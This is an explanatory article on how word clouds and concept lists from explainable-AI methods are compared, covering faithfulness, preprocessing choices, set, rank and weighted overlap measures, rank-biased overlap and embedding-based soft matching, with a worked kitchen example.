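# Measuring the similarity of word clouds and concept lists produced by different explanation methods

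## Word lists as explanations, and what it means to compare them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Many of its methods highlight the regions of an image that drove a decision, which shows where the evidence was but not what it was, as Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) point out in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*. Another large group of methods produces words, such as a word cloud for the features that an image classifier extracts from a picture, a set of concepts that feed into a decision, or a short phrase for a single neuron (one of the small computing units in a network). Here, an explainer is any method that produces words, and a word list is its output, whether that is a cloud, a ranking with weights or the content words of a sentence.

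People who build explainers often evaluate the words they produce by computing how similar they are to a reference list. This list may come from a captioner (a system that describes the image without reference to the model under study), a rival explainer, a known label, or a second run of the same explainer. The similarity formulas come from language processing. Some count shared words, while others turn text into vectors and measure the angle between them. These scores are easy to compute, but their meaning depends heavily on how both lists were produced.

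### How explainers arrive at words

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) builds a word cloud by generating many sentences and counting their words. It starts from an image classifier's feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its final decision. A small translator network, trained on pairs of images and captions, converts that vector into input for a language model. The language model generates 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words each, and the researchers discard the rare words and draw a cloud from the frequent ones. For images that the classifier labelled as steam locomotives, the cloud contained "smoke", "train" and "track". Counting over so many sentences filters out spurious words that appear only once or twice, but not words that are frequent because captions of such scenes usually contain them.

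Other explanation methods draw their words from a fixed vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label single neurons using CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. They pass a collection of images through the network and record how strongly the neuron responds to each. They also use CLIP to score how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best track its responses across the collection. One neuron, for example, was labeled "nursery". Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, produce a longer list. They express CLIP's representation of one image as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases.

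A method that picks words from a fixed vocabulary cannot return a word outside it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by having a language model propose concepts. An image generator draws each concept, and the neuron's response to the images becomes the concept's score, which informs the next proposal. One neuron's initial label was "pool table", but it responded more strongly to "weightlifting".

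Explanation methods can also work backwards from the inputs that activate a neuron most. MILAN, an earlier system that Oikarinen and Weng summarise, learned to caption a neuron's most activating images from descriptions that people had written for such sets. Recent studies use a general language model instead. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives the model up to five top samples and asks for one sentence that completes "this neuron activates for ...". For neurons inside language models, *ADAG* (2026) supplies text excerpts with the activating words marked. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) supplies captions of image patches, each with an activation score from 0 to 10. In its printed example, the same neuron scored 5 on a grassy field and 6 on a cloudy sky. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang, Zhang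 and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, so a short phrase may describe one of them accurately and omit the rest.

A text classifier's input already consists of words, so the explainer only has to find the ones that matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes random subsets of words from a document, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum of at most K words to those changes. They applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) explains that a LIME weight of 0.15 for "Posting"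 means that removing the word lowers the predicted probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) extracts influential words with LIME, with single-word deletion, and with the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the input.

Finally, researchers can ask a language model what a class of things looks like. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* to build classifiers whose decisions pass through a layer of named concepts. In one prompt, they gave GPT-3 two worked examples (a goldfish and a beer glass) and asked for the most important features for recognising another class. For a scuba diver, its answers included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses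 two of their prompts with GPT-4.

A list of this last kind does not yet explain the classifier when it is created, because the language model produces it without using the classifier. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) warns that there is no guarantee that the classifier's features can detect the listed concepts. Training later ties each concept to a unit in the network, and the researchers discard the concepts for which this fails. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Oikarinen and colleagues began with 177 concepts and kept 142 after all their filters.

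### Embeddings, cosine similarity and faithfulness

An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to a word or text, so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. Some encoders embed single words, while others embed whole sentences. The sentence encoder in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026) turns a short text into 384 numbers. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so it can score a photograph against a word.

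Cosine similarity is the usual score for how close two embeddings are. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction, and lengthening or shortening either vector does not change it. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* rejects reading the score as a percentage: a cosine of 0.5 does not mean that half the meaning is preserved, and a step on the cosine scale is not equivalent to a step on a scale of word overlap.

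Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model responds to or uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce explanations that sound right but may have no bearing on the classifier's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation short of the full model leaves something out.

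There is no settled way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validation as an open problem, because every test relies on a proxy and conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

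Agarwal and colleagues approximated a classifier of breast masses by a weighted sum of fourteen everyday adjectives. The top words were "asymmetric" and "large" for malignant masses and "round" and "symmetric" for benign ones, which fits what radiologists know. Yet the cosine between the classifier's real weights and the weights rebuilt from the adjectives was only 0.11. The list is highly plausible but accounts for a small part of what the classifier computes. A similarity score between two word lists could not have revealed this, because it is calculated without using the model being explained.

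### Three comparisons with the same formulas

*When Stability Fails* (2026) studies language models that select genes from experimental data. It uses the same overlap formula to measure how well a model's selections match across repeated runs of the same prompt, across reworded prompts, and against a reference set from a standard statistical method. A model that returned the same wrong genes on every run would get a perfect score for stability but a low score against the reference. Overlap scores in studies of word lists are ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to distinguish three comparisons by what a list is compared with.

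When an explainer's words are compared with those of a captioner or a second explainer, the score measures whether the two sources use similar words for the same thing. Taghanaki and colleagues, for example, compare their word clouds with captions from the image captioner BLIP. A captioner has no access to the classifier, so a match is evidence that the explainer's words suit the image, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses what those words describe. Two explainers both analyze the classifier, but if they also share a vocabulary or a language model, some of their agreement comes from what they share.

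When the correct label is known, the score measures whether the explainer recovers an answpeople have independent reason to believe. Oikarinen and Weng use the neurons in a classifier's last layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name can be used as the correct description. These labels are more closely tied to the model than a caption is. Jacovi and Goldberg still advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because such labels reflect what a model should do. With the newsgroup classifier, for example, LIME would have scored worse against a reference list of sensible words about atheism for returning "Posting", even though the classifier did rely on that word.

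Rerunning the same explainer measures its stability. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reran LIME on a document about cryptography and got "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated the concept list for their classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy hardly changed (71.89% against an average of 71.95%), but the concepts behind individual decisions, and their weights, could differ considerably. Studies also need to define what counts as a rerun. *LoCo* (2026), which checks the stability of a graph that language models generate, separately tests five fresh generations, three rewordings of the prompt, and a switch between four language models. Switching models is closer to comparing explainers than to rerunning one.

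### Choices before any score

Two teams with the same raw output can report different similarity scores because they cleaned the words differently. Papers often describe this cleaning in only one line of an appendix.

The standard way to make a word cloud, as Castella and Sutton (2013) describe in *Word Storms*, is to remove stop words and keep the most frequent words that remain. Stop words are words such as "the", "of" and "with", which are so common that any two English texts share them. Some filters are stricter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares how different models represent the same words, keeps only lower-case alphabetic words of more than three letters. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the same filter would remove "car" and "bus" from a word list for street scenes. Leaving the text raw also causes problems. *Context-Dependent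 Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* splits text at spaces and keeps the punctuation, to reproduce an earlier analysis, so "sink" and "sink," count as different words.

Comparing word lists requires deciding whether plurals and other inflected forms count as the same word. Words can be reduced to lemmas, which are dictionary forms ("knife" for "knives"), or to stems, which are cruder forms that a program makes by chopping off endings. Without this step, variants of one word take up several places in the list. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off their filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". Reducing words to lemmas would merge the first two, and dropping the article would merge the third with them. Lemmas would still leave "couch" and "sofa" separate, since they are different words for the same object.

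Comparing lists also requires deciding whether to split phrases. If "steering wheel" stays whole, it matches only another "steering wheel", but if it is split into two words, it half-matches "wheel". Splitting can produce nonsense, such as "great" and "white" from "great white shark". Full sentences have to be turned into lists before counting overlap makes sense. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) trains a separate model to do this, which reduces a sentence about a hen to "brown" and "white chest". Bhalla and colleagues drop a two-word phrase from their vocabulary if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average embedding of its two words. Such thresholds are conventions, and they vary. Oikarinen and colleagues delete concepts longer than 30 characters, while *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) follows a similar procedure but allows 50.

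The comparison also depends on the cut-off k, the number of words each list keeps. LIME sets k before fitting the weights. Bhalla and colleagues show seven concepts per image, although the decompositions behind their examples contain between seven and twenty. A small k limits the comparison to the most prominent words, so a single substitution has a large effect, while a large k adds lower-ranked words, which are often included by chance. If one list has five words and the other twenty, at least fifteen words in the longer list will have no match, however good the explanations are.

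Finally, the size or weight of a word means different things in different lists. In Castella and Sutton's ordinary word cloud, font size is proportional to frequency, though they mention tf-idf as an alternative, which gives less weight to words common across the whole collection of documents. A LIME weight measures an effect on the classifier's output. Agarwal and colleagues' weights measure alignment with a classifier and, unlike counts, can be negative. Taghanaki and colleagues describe font size as the strength of a feature, but they compute how often a word occurs in sampled sentences. This frequency equals importance only if features appear in the language model's output in proportion to their role in the classifier. Anyone who compares weights across two lists should first check that both measure the same kind of quantity.

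### The kitchen lists

As an invented example of these choices, suppose that two sources each produce a word list for the category "kitchen", and that each number is how often a word occurred in that source's sentences.

| List A | Count | List B | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 10 | kitchen | 9 |
| stove | 6 | oven | 6 |
| sink | 5 | sink | 4 |
| counter | 4 | fridge | 3 |
| refrigerator | 3 | window | 2 |

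Both lists are already clean (lower case, singular, without stop words or phrases, cut off at k = 5, with size showing frequency), but comparing them still requires some decisions. The heaviest word in each is the name of the category itself, and a rule like the one Oikarinen and colleagues use against concepts too close to the class name would delete it from both. A cut-off of three would remove "refrigerator" and "fridge", which mean the same thing. At k = 5 both survive, but a lemmatiser still treats them as unrelated because each has its own dictionary entry. The counts add up to 28 in list A and 24 in list B, so raw counts and shares of the total will give slightly different results. "Stove" and "oven" are a harder case because they name different things that often sit in one appliance. Whether the pair deserves credit depends on how fine a distinction the explanation was supposed to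 draw.

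## Counting shared words: sets, ranks and weights

The simplest way to compare two word lists is to count the words they share. The kitchen lists share two, "kitchen" and "sink". To turn that count into a score, a researcher has to decide what to divide it by, whether large words should count for more than small ones, and whether the order of the words matters. Different decisions give these two lists scores anywhere from 0 to 1.

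### What to divide by

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. In symbols, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A ∩ B is the set of words in both lists, A ∪ B is the set of words in at least one, and the bars give the number of words in a set. The kitchen lists contain 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 distinct words, so their Jaccard index is 2/8 = 0.25. The other common set measures use different denominators.

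| Measure | Formula | Kitchen lists |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | shared / distinct words in both lists together | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Dice score | 2 × shared / (length of A + length of B) | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Overlap coefficient | shared / length of the shorter list | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Precision | shared / length of the explainer's list | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Recall | shared / length of the reference list | 2/5 = 0.40 |
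| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.40 |
| Top-k feature agreement | shared among the top k of each / k | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Precision and recall require one of the lists to be the reference, here list B. Precision is the share of the explainer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference words that appear in the explainer's list. F1 combines the two and is equal to the Dice score. Jaccard (J) and Dice can be computed from each other, since Dice = 2J / (1 + J). They always rank pairs of lists in the same order, so a paper gains nothing by reporting both.

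Jaccard values fall faster than many readers expect. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, point out that two ten-word lists that differ in one word score 9/11, or 0.82. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, show that two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of 0.5 still share two-thirds of their words.

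Top-k feature agreement comes from research on explainers that give every input feature a weight. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) uses it together with stricter versions, all taken from earlier work by Krishna and colleagues. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both explainers give its weight the same sign. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same rank in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires both. The sign matters for LIME's word lists. If "Posting" were evidence for atheism in one explanation and against it in another, plain feature agreement would still count the word as a match. The kitchen lists have a rank agreement of 0.40, because "kitchen" is first in both and "sink" is third in both.

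### Lists of different lengths

For lists of equal length, every measure in the table except Jaccard gives the same number, but the scores differ when one list is longer. Suppose we cut list A to its top three words (kitchen, stove, sink) and keep all five in list B. Precision and the overlap coefficient rise from 0.40 to 0.67, F1 to 0.50, and Jaccard to 2/6, or 0.33, although the explanation has not improved. Only recall stays at 0.40.

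The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient can give very different values for the same lists. In *LoCo*, four language models each list the pairs of categories that can describe the same region of an image, such as "sky" and "cloud". These lists are not explanations, but their similarity is calculated in the same way. Averaged over pairs of models, the Jaccard index ranged from 35.8% to 70.3% across four image datasets, while the overlap coefficient ranged from 79.7% to 93.9%.

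| Dataset | Pairs listed, smallest to largest | Jaccard | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 25 to 38 | 70.3% | 93.9% |
| COCO | 98 to 456 | 35.8% | 88.6% |
| NUS | 157 to 597 | 40.9% | 84.5% |
| Visual Genome | 438 to 882 | 48.9% | 79.7% |

Much of the gap comes from the difference in set sizes. On COCO, even if the set of 456 pairs had contained all 98 pairs in the smallest set, the Jaccard index of the two would have been only 98/456, or 21%, while the overlap coefficient would have been 100%. The two measures also give different orderings of the datasets by how alike the models are. COCO has the lowest Jaccard index of the four datasets but the second-highest overlap coefficient.

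The overlap coefficient suits cases where one list is short for a good reason, such as a three-word neuron label compared with a cloud of thirty words. But it is easily inflated, since a list containing only "kitchen" has an overlap coefficient of 1 with any list that includes the word. When a list is very short, a single match can also change both measures sharply. *LoCo* compares 70 COCO pairs on which all four models agreed with the pairs derived from WordNet, a database of relations between words. Only three pairs came from WordNet, and one of them was among the 70, giving a Jaccard index of 1.4% and an overlap coefficient of 33.3%. One more match would have doubled both.

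Reporting both measures is therefore an easy way to check the effect of length. *When Stability Fails* does this for its gene lists and finds the same order of models with both, so unequal lengths do not explain the low scores there. In the same study, a Jaccard index of 0 with the reference set can mean either that a model returned no genes or that it returned only wrong ones. With an empty list, the overlap coefficient is 0/0, which is undefined, and *LoCo* prints it as 0.0% by convention.

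### Adding the size of the words

In a word cloud, sharing the largest word should probably count for more than sharing the smallest. The weighted Jaccard index takes each word's count in both lists (zero if the word is absent), adds up the smaller counts, and divides by the sum of the larger counts:

J_w(A, B) = Σ min(a_i, b_i) / Σ max(a_i, b_i)

Only "kitchen" and "sink" appear in both kitchen lists, so the numerator is the sum of their smaller counts, 9 + 4 = 13. The denominator is the sum of their larger counts, 10 and 5, and the counts of the six unshared words, 6, 4, 3, 6, 3 and 2, which makes 39 in total. The score is 13/39 = 0.33, compared with 0.25 without weights.

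This measure depends on each list's total count. If list B came from ten times as many sentences and every count in it rose tenfold, the score would drop to 15/253, or 0.06, although the cloud would look the same. Dividing each count by its list's total fixes this, and the kitchen lists then score 0.35 however many sentences each source produced.

The cosine of the two count vectors needs no such correction, because multiplying all the counts in a list by the same positive number does not change it. Each distinct word is one entry in the vector. The numerator is 10 × 9 for "kitchen" plus 5 × 4 for "sink", or 110. The sums of squares are 186 for list A and 146 for list B, so the cosine is 110 / √(186 × 146) = 0.67. This cosine uses no embeddings, so "stove" and "oven" count as unrelated, like any other two different words.

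The cosine here is twice the weighted Jaccard index because it multiplies counts, which gives frequent words disproportionate weight. "Kitchen" supplies 90 of the 110 points in the cosine's numerator and more than half of each sum of squares. Doubling its count in both lists would raise the cosine to 0.87 and the weighted Jaccard index to 0.45. Removing the word would lower them to 0.27 and 0.14. Since "kitchen" is the name of the category, which almost any source would mention, much of either score provides little information about the explainer.

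LIME explanations often have one dominant word as well. Burger, Walter and Le study how much LIME's explanation changes when someone rewords a text slightly without changing the classifier's prediction. In one description of symptoms, they replaced "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". The Jaccard index between the old and new explanations was 0.72, and a version that weighted each word by its importance in the original explanation gave 0.90. "Heartburn" ranked first in both explanations, with an original weight of 1.77, compared with 0.59 for the next word.

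### Adding the order of the words

Ranks are useful when two explainers' weights measure different quantities, but they discard information. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this with two pairs of invented explanations, which they scored with Pearson's correlation (how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) and Spearman's (the same calculation on ranks). The weights in one pair were so nearly proportional that Pearson's correlation was 1, but the ranks differed greatly. The other pair had a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83, because the researchers ranked features by magnitude, ignoring sign.

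One way to include order is to calculate a set measure at every depth, starting with the top word of each list, then the top two, and so on. In *How Many Topics?*, Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014) average the Jaccard index over all depths and call the result average Jaccard. They designed it for topic models, which find recurring themes in a collection of texts and present each theme as a list of its top words. The table below shows the calculation for the kitchen lists. Its last column is for rank-biased overlap, which builds on the same steps.

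| Depth | Word added to A / B | Shared so far | Jaccard | Shared / depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen / kitchen | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | stove / oven | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | sink / sink | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | counter / fridge | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | refrigerator / window | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The average of the Jaccard column is 0.48, nearly double the plain Jaccard index of 0.25, because a word shared at the top counts again at every later depth. Greene and colleagues give an example where the average is lower than the plain index, using the lists "album, music, best, award, win" and "sport, best, win, medal, award". The lists share three of their seven distinct words, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.43, but the average is only 0.15 because the matches come late. Their pair is therefore more similar than the kitchen lists by plain Jaccard but much less similar by average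 Jaccard.

Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule are older measures of order, designed for two rankings of the same items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The kitchen lists share only one pair of words, "kitchen" and "sink", and both lists put "kitchen" ahead of "sink". Tau on the shared words alone is therefore 1, a useless description of lists that mostly differ.

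Unshared words are usually included by assuming that a missing word ranks somewhere below the cut-off. The eight distinct words form 28 pairs. Six pairs, such as "stove" and "counter", are undecided because both words are missing from the same list. Of the other 22, the lists order 11 alike and 11 differently. For example, both lists put "kitchen" first, but list A puts "stove" above "oven" and list B does the reverse. Tau on the decided pairs is (11 − 11) / 22 = 0.

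Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves between the lists. It also needs a rule for missing words. Burger, Walter and Le count each one as a move of half the list's length. "Kitchen" and "sink" do not move, and the three words of list A that are missing from list B add 2.5 places each, for a total of 7.5. The total for two five-word lists with nothing in common would be 12.5, so the similarity is 1 − 7.5/12.5 = 0.40. Another convention places each missing word at rank six, just below the cut-off, and counts the words missing from either list. The total is then 14 out of a possible 30, and the similarity is 1 − 14/30 = 0.53.

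These rules can produce odd results. Under the half-length rule, a five-word list and its reverse are 12 places apart, almost as far as two lists with no words in common. Mantyla and colleagues found a stranger case when they compared ten-word lists using Spearman's correlation and gave each missing word the lowest rank. Two lists with no shared words scored −0.86, which is better than the −1 for two lists of the same ten words in opposite order.

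### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010, needs no special rule for missing words. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out the calculation in steps. At each depth d, count the words that the two top-d lists share and divide by d. This is the agreement A_d, the last column of the table above. Then add up the agreements with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step:

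RBO = (1 − p) × (A_1 + p A_2 + p² A_3 + p³ A_4 + ...)

The factor (1 − p) makes the weights add up to 1 over infinitely long lists. With p = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.0729 and 0.0656 for the first five depths. Multiplying each weight by the kitchen agreement at that depth and adding the results gives 0.100 + 0.045 + 0.054 + 0.036 + 0.026, or 0.26.

This truncated score is misleadingly low. Even two identical five-word lists would score only 0.41, the sum of the first five weights. The common remedy is to assume that agreement stays at its last observed value at all later ranks. That adds A_5 × p⁵ = 0.40 × 0.59 = 0.24, giving the kitchen lists an extrapolated RBO of 0.50.

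RBO also has bounds, which show how much the score depends on that assumption. With only five words and p = 0.9, they are far apart. If the two sources shared no more words below rank five, the RBO of the full rankings would be 0.37. If every unmatched word appeared in the other list as soon as possible and the lists agreed completely from then on, it would be 0.82. Some lists, such as a LIME explanation limited to five words, end at the cut-off, so there is nothing to extrapolate to. An alternative for these lists is to divide the truncated score by its maximum, which gives 0.26/0.41 = 0.64. Papers that report RBO should state which version they used, because the same lists and the same p can yield 0.26, 0.50 or 0.64.

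The parameter p sets how quickly the weights shrink. It can be read as the probability that a person going down both lists moves on to the next rank each time. According to Corsi and Urbano, this person compares on average 5 items for p = 0.8, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95. The kitchen lists have an extrapolated RBO of 0.76 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.8 and 0.50 at p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, the score approaches 0.40, the plain proportion of shared words. The pair scores higher at small values of p because its first words match.

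Mantyla and colleagues use p = 0.9 for ten-word lists, as RBO's inventors suggested, and say that future work should establish which value best matches what users expect. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, choose p from the number of words a reader is likely to look at, which is easier to defend than using a default value. For film reviews of about 230 words, they want the top five words to carry 90% of the weight, which gives p = 0.75. For texts of about 11 words, they want the top two to carry 95%, which gives p = 0.32.

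Words with equal counts are another problem, and they are common at the bottom of a word cloud, where counts are small. Breaking ties at random adds noise to the score. Breaking them alphabetically inflates the score when the same words are tied in both lists, because those words then appear in the same arbitrary order. Corsi and Urbano compared random tie-breaking with using the same fixed order in both lists. The difference in RBO was large enough to show at two decimal places in 10% of cases for search-engine rankings and 66% for artificial rankings.

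They develop three ways to handle ties. Suppose "stove" and "sink" tie for second place in list A, and "oven" and "sink" tie for second place in list B. The agreement at depth 2 would be 1.00 if "sink" came first in both ties, and 0.50 otherwise.

- The first approach treats tied words as sharing the higher rank. Each top-2 list then contains three words, two of them shared, and the agreement is 4/6 = 0.67.
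- The second averages over every possible order of the tied words, which gives 0.625. It suits comparisons with a reference list.
- The third starts from the same average but divides by the overlap that the ties leave measurable, which gives 0.83. It suits comparisons in which neither list is the reference, and it guarantees that a list with ties has an RBO of 1 with itself.

### How much the choice matters

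Mantyla and colleagues use two lists of the same ten words in opposite order to show how far the measures can diverge. The Jaccard index is 1, Spearman's correlation is −1, and extrapolated RBO at p = 0.9 is 0.51. They recommend RBO because its value falls near the middle of its range, which fits the intuition that such lists are partly alike. But the ten observed ranks contribute only 0.16 of the 0.51. About 0.35 comes from the extrapolation term, which assumes complete agreement from rank eleven onward because the two lists contain the same words by rank ten.

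Burger, Chen and Le compare the measures on a larger scale. They shuffled a list of 50 features 50,000 times and scored each shuffled list against the original, focusing on the top five. The Jaccard index, Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation returned zero for more than half of the shuffles, while RBO varied smoothly. The zeros arise because a random shuffle has a 58% chance of putting none of the original top five back in the top five. For the remaining shuffles, Jaccard can take only five values (1/9, 1/4, 3/7, 2/3 and 1), which explains the steps in their plot.

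RBO varied more smoothly partly because it used ranks below the top five, whereas the other measures were given only the top five. If two lists contain only five words each and share none of them, RBO is also zero. The researchers wanted a smooth measure to guide a search for small rewordings that change LIME's explanation, which depends on detecting small improvements, but smoothness does not show that a measure matches people's judgement of similarity. RBO also ignores the explainer's own weights. Its weights depend only on rank, so the kitchen lists would score the same if "stove" had occurred nine times instead of six.

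Burger, Walter and Le later ran the same kind of search with nine measures, and LIME looked either very fragile or very robust depending on the measure. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity between the two explanations below a threshold. For short tweets and a threshold of 50%, the attacks succeeded in 100% of cases with Kendall's tau, 88% with Jaccard, 7% with RBO at p = 0.9, and 0% with weighted Jaccard. The figure for Kendall's tau needs a caveat, because the formula they print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, which is the complement of rank agreement. Under that formula, one new word at the top moves every other word down a place and can bring the score to zero, whereas a count of reordered pairs would hardly change.

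The measures do not always disagree so sharply. Mantyla and colleagues ran a topic model 20 times on 271,236 messages that programmers had written about changes to the Firefox browser, grouped the resulting topics into 20 clusters, and measured the similarity of the word lists within each cluster. Jaccard, Spearman's correlation, RBO and a fourth measure based on distances between topics correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.98 across the clusters. Their values still differed, and the least stable cluster had a Jaccard index of 0.29 but a Spearman correlation of −0.30. The choice of measure may therefore matter little for sorting lists from most to least similar, but it matters a great deal when a study sets a threshold or compares its scores with numbers from another paper. Any such number also depends on how often lists of that length match by chance, which none of these formulas corrects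 for.

### Different words for the same thing

Every measure so far counts words as a match only if they are spelled identically, so "refrigerator" and "fridge" count as a complete disagreement, and so do "stove" and "oven". Replacing "oven" with "airport" and "fridge" with "volcano" in list B would leave every score for the kitchen lists unchanged. Weights and ranks do not fix this, because they only change how much an exact match or a mismatch counts. Some researchers have extended these formulas to give partial credit for synonyms, but that requires a separate source of information about word meanings.

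The same failure affects the tests of LIME. In the symptom description, the third most important word was "vomit" before the change, with a weight of 0.35, and "puked" afterwards, with a weight of 0.34. The two words have the same meaning and had the same rank, but the exact-match measures counted one word as lost and another as gained.

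## Matching words by meaning

Soft matching pairs words across two lists by similarity of meaning, so "fridge" can count as a match for "refrigerator", and "puked" for "vomit". It scores how similar two words are, usually with an embedding model, instead of requiring identical spelling. The overall score for the two lists depends on the model, the rule for pairing words, and how similar two words must be to count as a match.

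### From a table of similarities to a score

An encoder first turns every word in both lists into an embedding. The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity between each word in one list and each word in the other, and enters the results in a table. The table below uses invented values for the kitchen lists, with list A in the rows and list B in the columns.

| | kitchen | oven | sink | fridge | window |
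|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| stove | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| sink | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| counter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| refrigerator | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The next step is to pair the words one to one, so that no word counts twice. A greedy rule pairs the two words with the highest similarity in the table, sets them aside, and repeats this with the remaining words. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, without trying all 120 ways to pair five words with five others.

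Both methods pair the kitchen lists the same way, but they can differ when a word has two good matches. Suppose one list contains "cooker" and "burner" and the other contains "stove" and "oven". "Cooker" scores 0.9 with "stove" and 0.8 with "oven", while "burner" scores 0.8 with "stove" and 0.4 with "oven". The greedy rule pairs "cooker" with "stove" first, which leaves "burner" with "oven" and gives a total of 1.3. The Hungarian algorithm pairs "cooker" with "oven" and "burner" with "stove", for a total of 1.6. If only pairs above 0.75 count, the greedy rule finds one match and the Hungarian algorithm finds two. When no similarity is negative, the greedy total is at least half the best possible total.

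The last step turns the pairs into a score. Let S be the sum of the similarities of the matched pairs and m the number of pairs. The two usual scores are

mean matched similarity = S / m

soft Jaccard = S / (|A| + |B| − S)

The second formula is the ordinary Jaccard index with S in place of the number of shared words. For the kitchen lists, S is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.9. The mean matched similarity is 3.9/5, or 0.78. The soft Jaccard is 3.9/(10 − 3.9), or 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary Jaccard index.

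Unmatched words lower the soft Jaccard but not the mean matched similarity. If we again cut list A to its top three words and keep all five in list B, the only remaining matches are "kitchen", "sink" and the pair "stove" and "oven". The mean matched similarity rises to 2.7/3, or 0.90, because it excludes "fridge" and "window", which no longer have partners. The soft Jaccard falls to 2.7/(8 − 2.7), or 0.51. A mean matched similarity is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of both lists.

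### Where to set the threshold

"Counter" and "window" add 0.3 to S although neither is a reasonable substitute for the other. This happens because one-to-one pairing forces leftover words together, and most encoders give even unrelated words some similarity. Many studies therefore count a pair only if its similarity passes a threshold. Each pair that passes counts as a full match, so the number of these pairs replaces S in the soft Jaccard formula.

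Using a threshold removes credit for poor pairs, but the score jumps whenever the threshold crosses a pair's similarity. Depending on the threshold, the kitchen lists can score anything from the plain Jaccard index to a perfect match.

| Threshold | Pairs that count | Thresholded soft Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | kitchen, sink | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 0.75 | the above, and refrigerator–fridge | 3/7 = 0.43 |
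| 0.65 | the above, and stove–oven | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 0.25 | the above, and counter–window | 5/5 = 1.00 |

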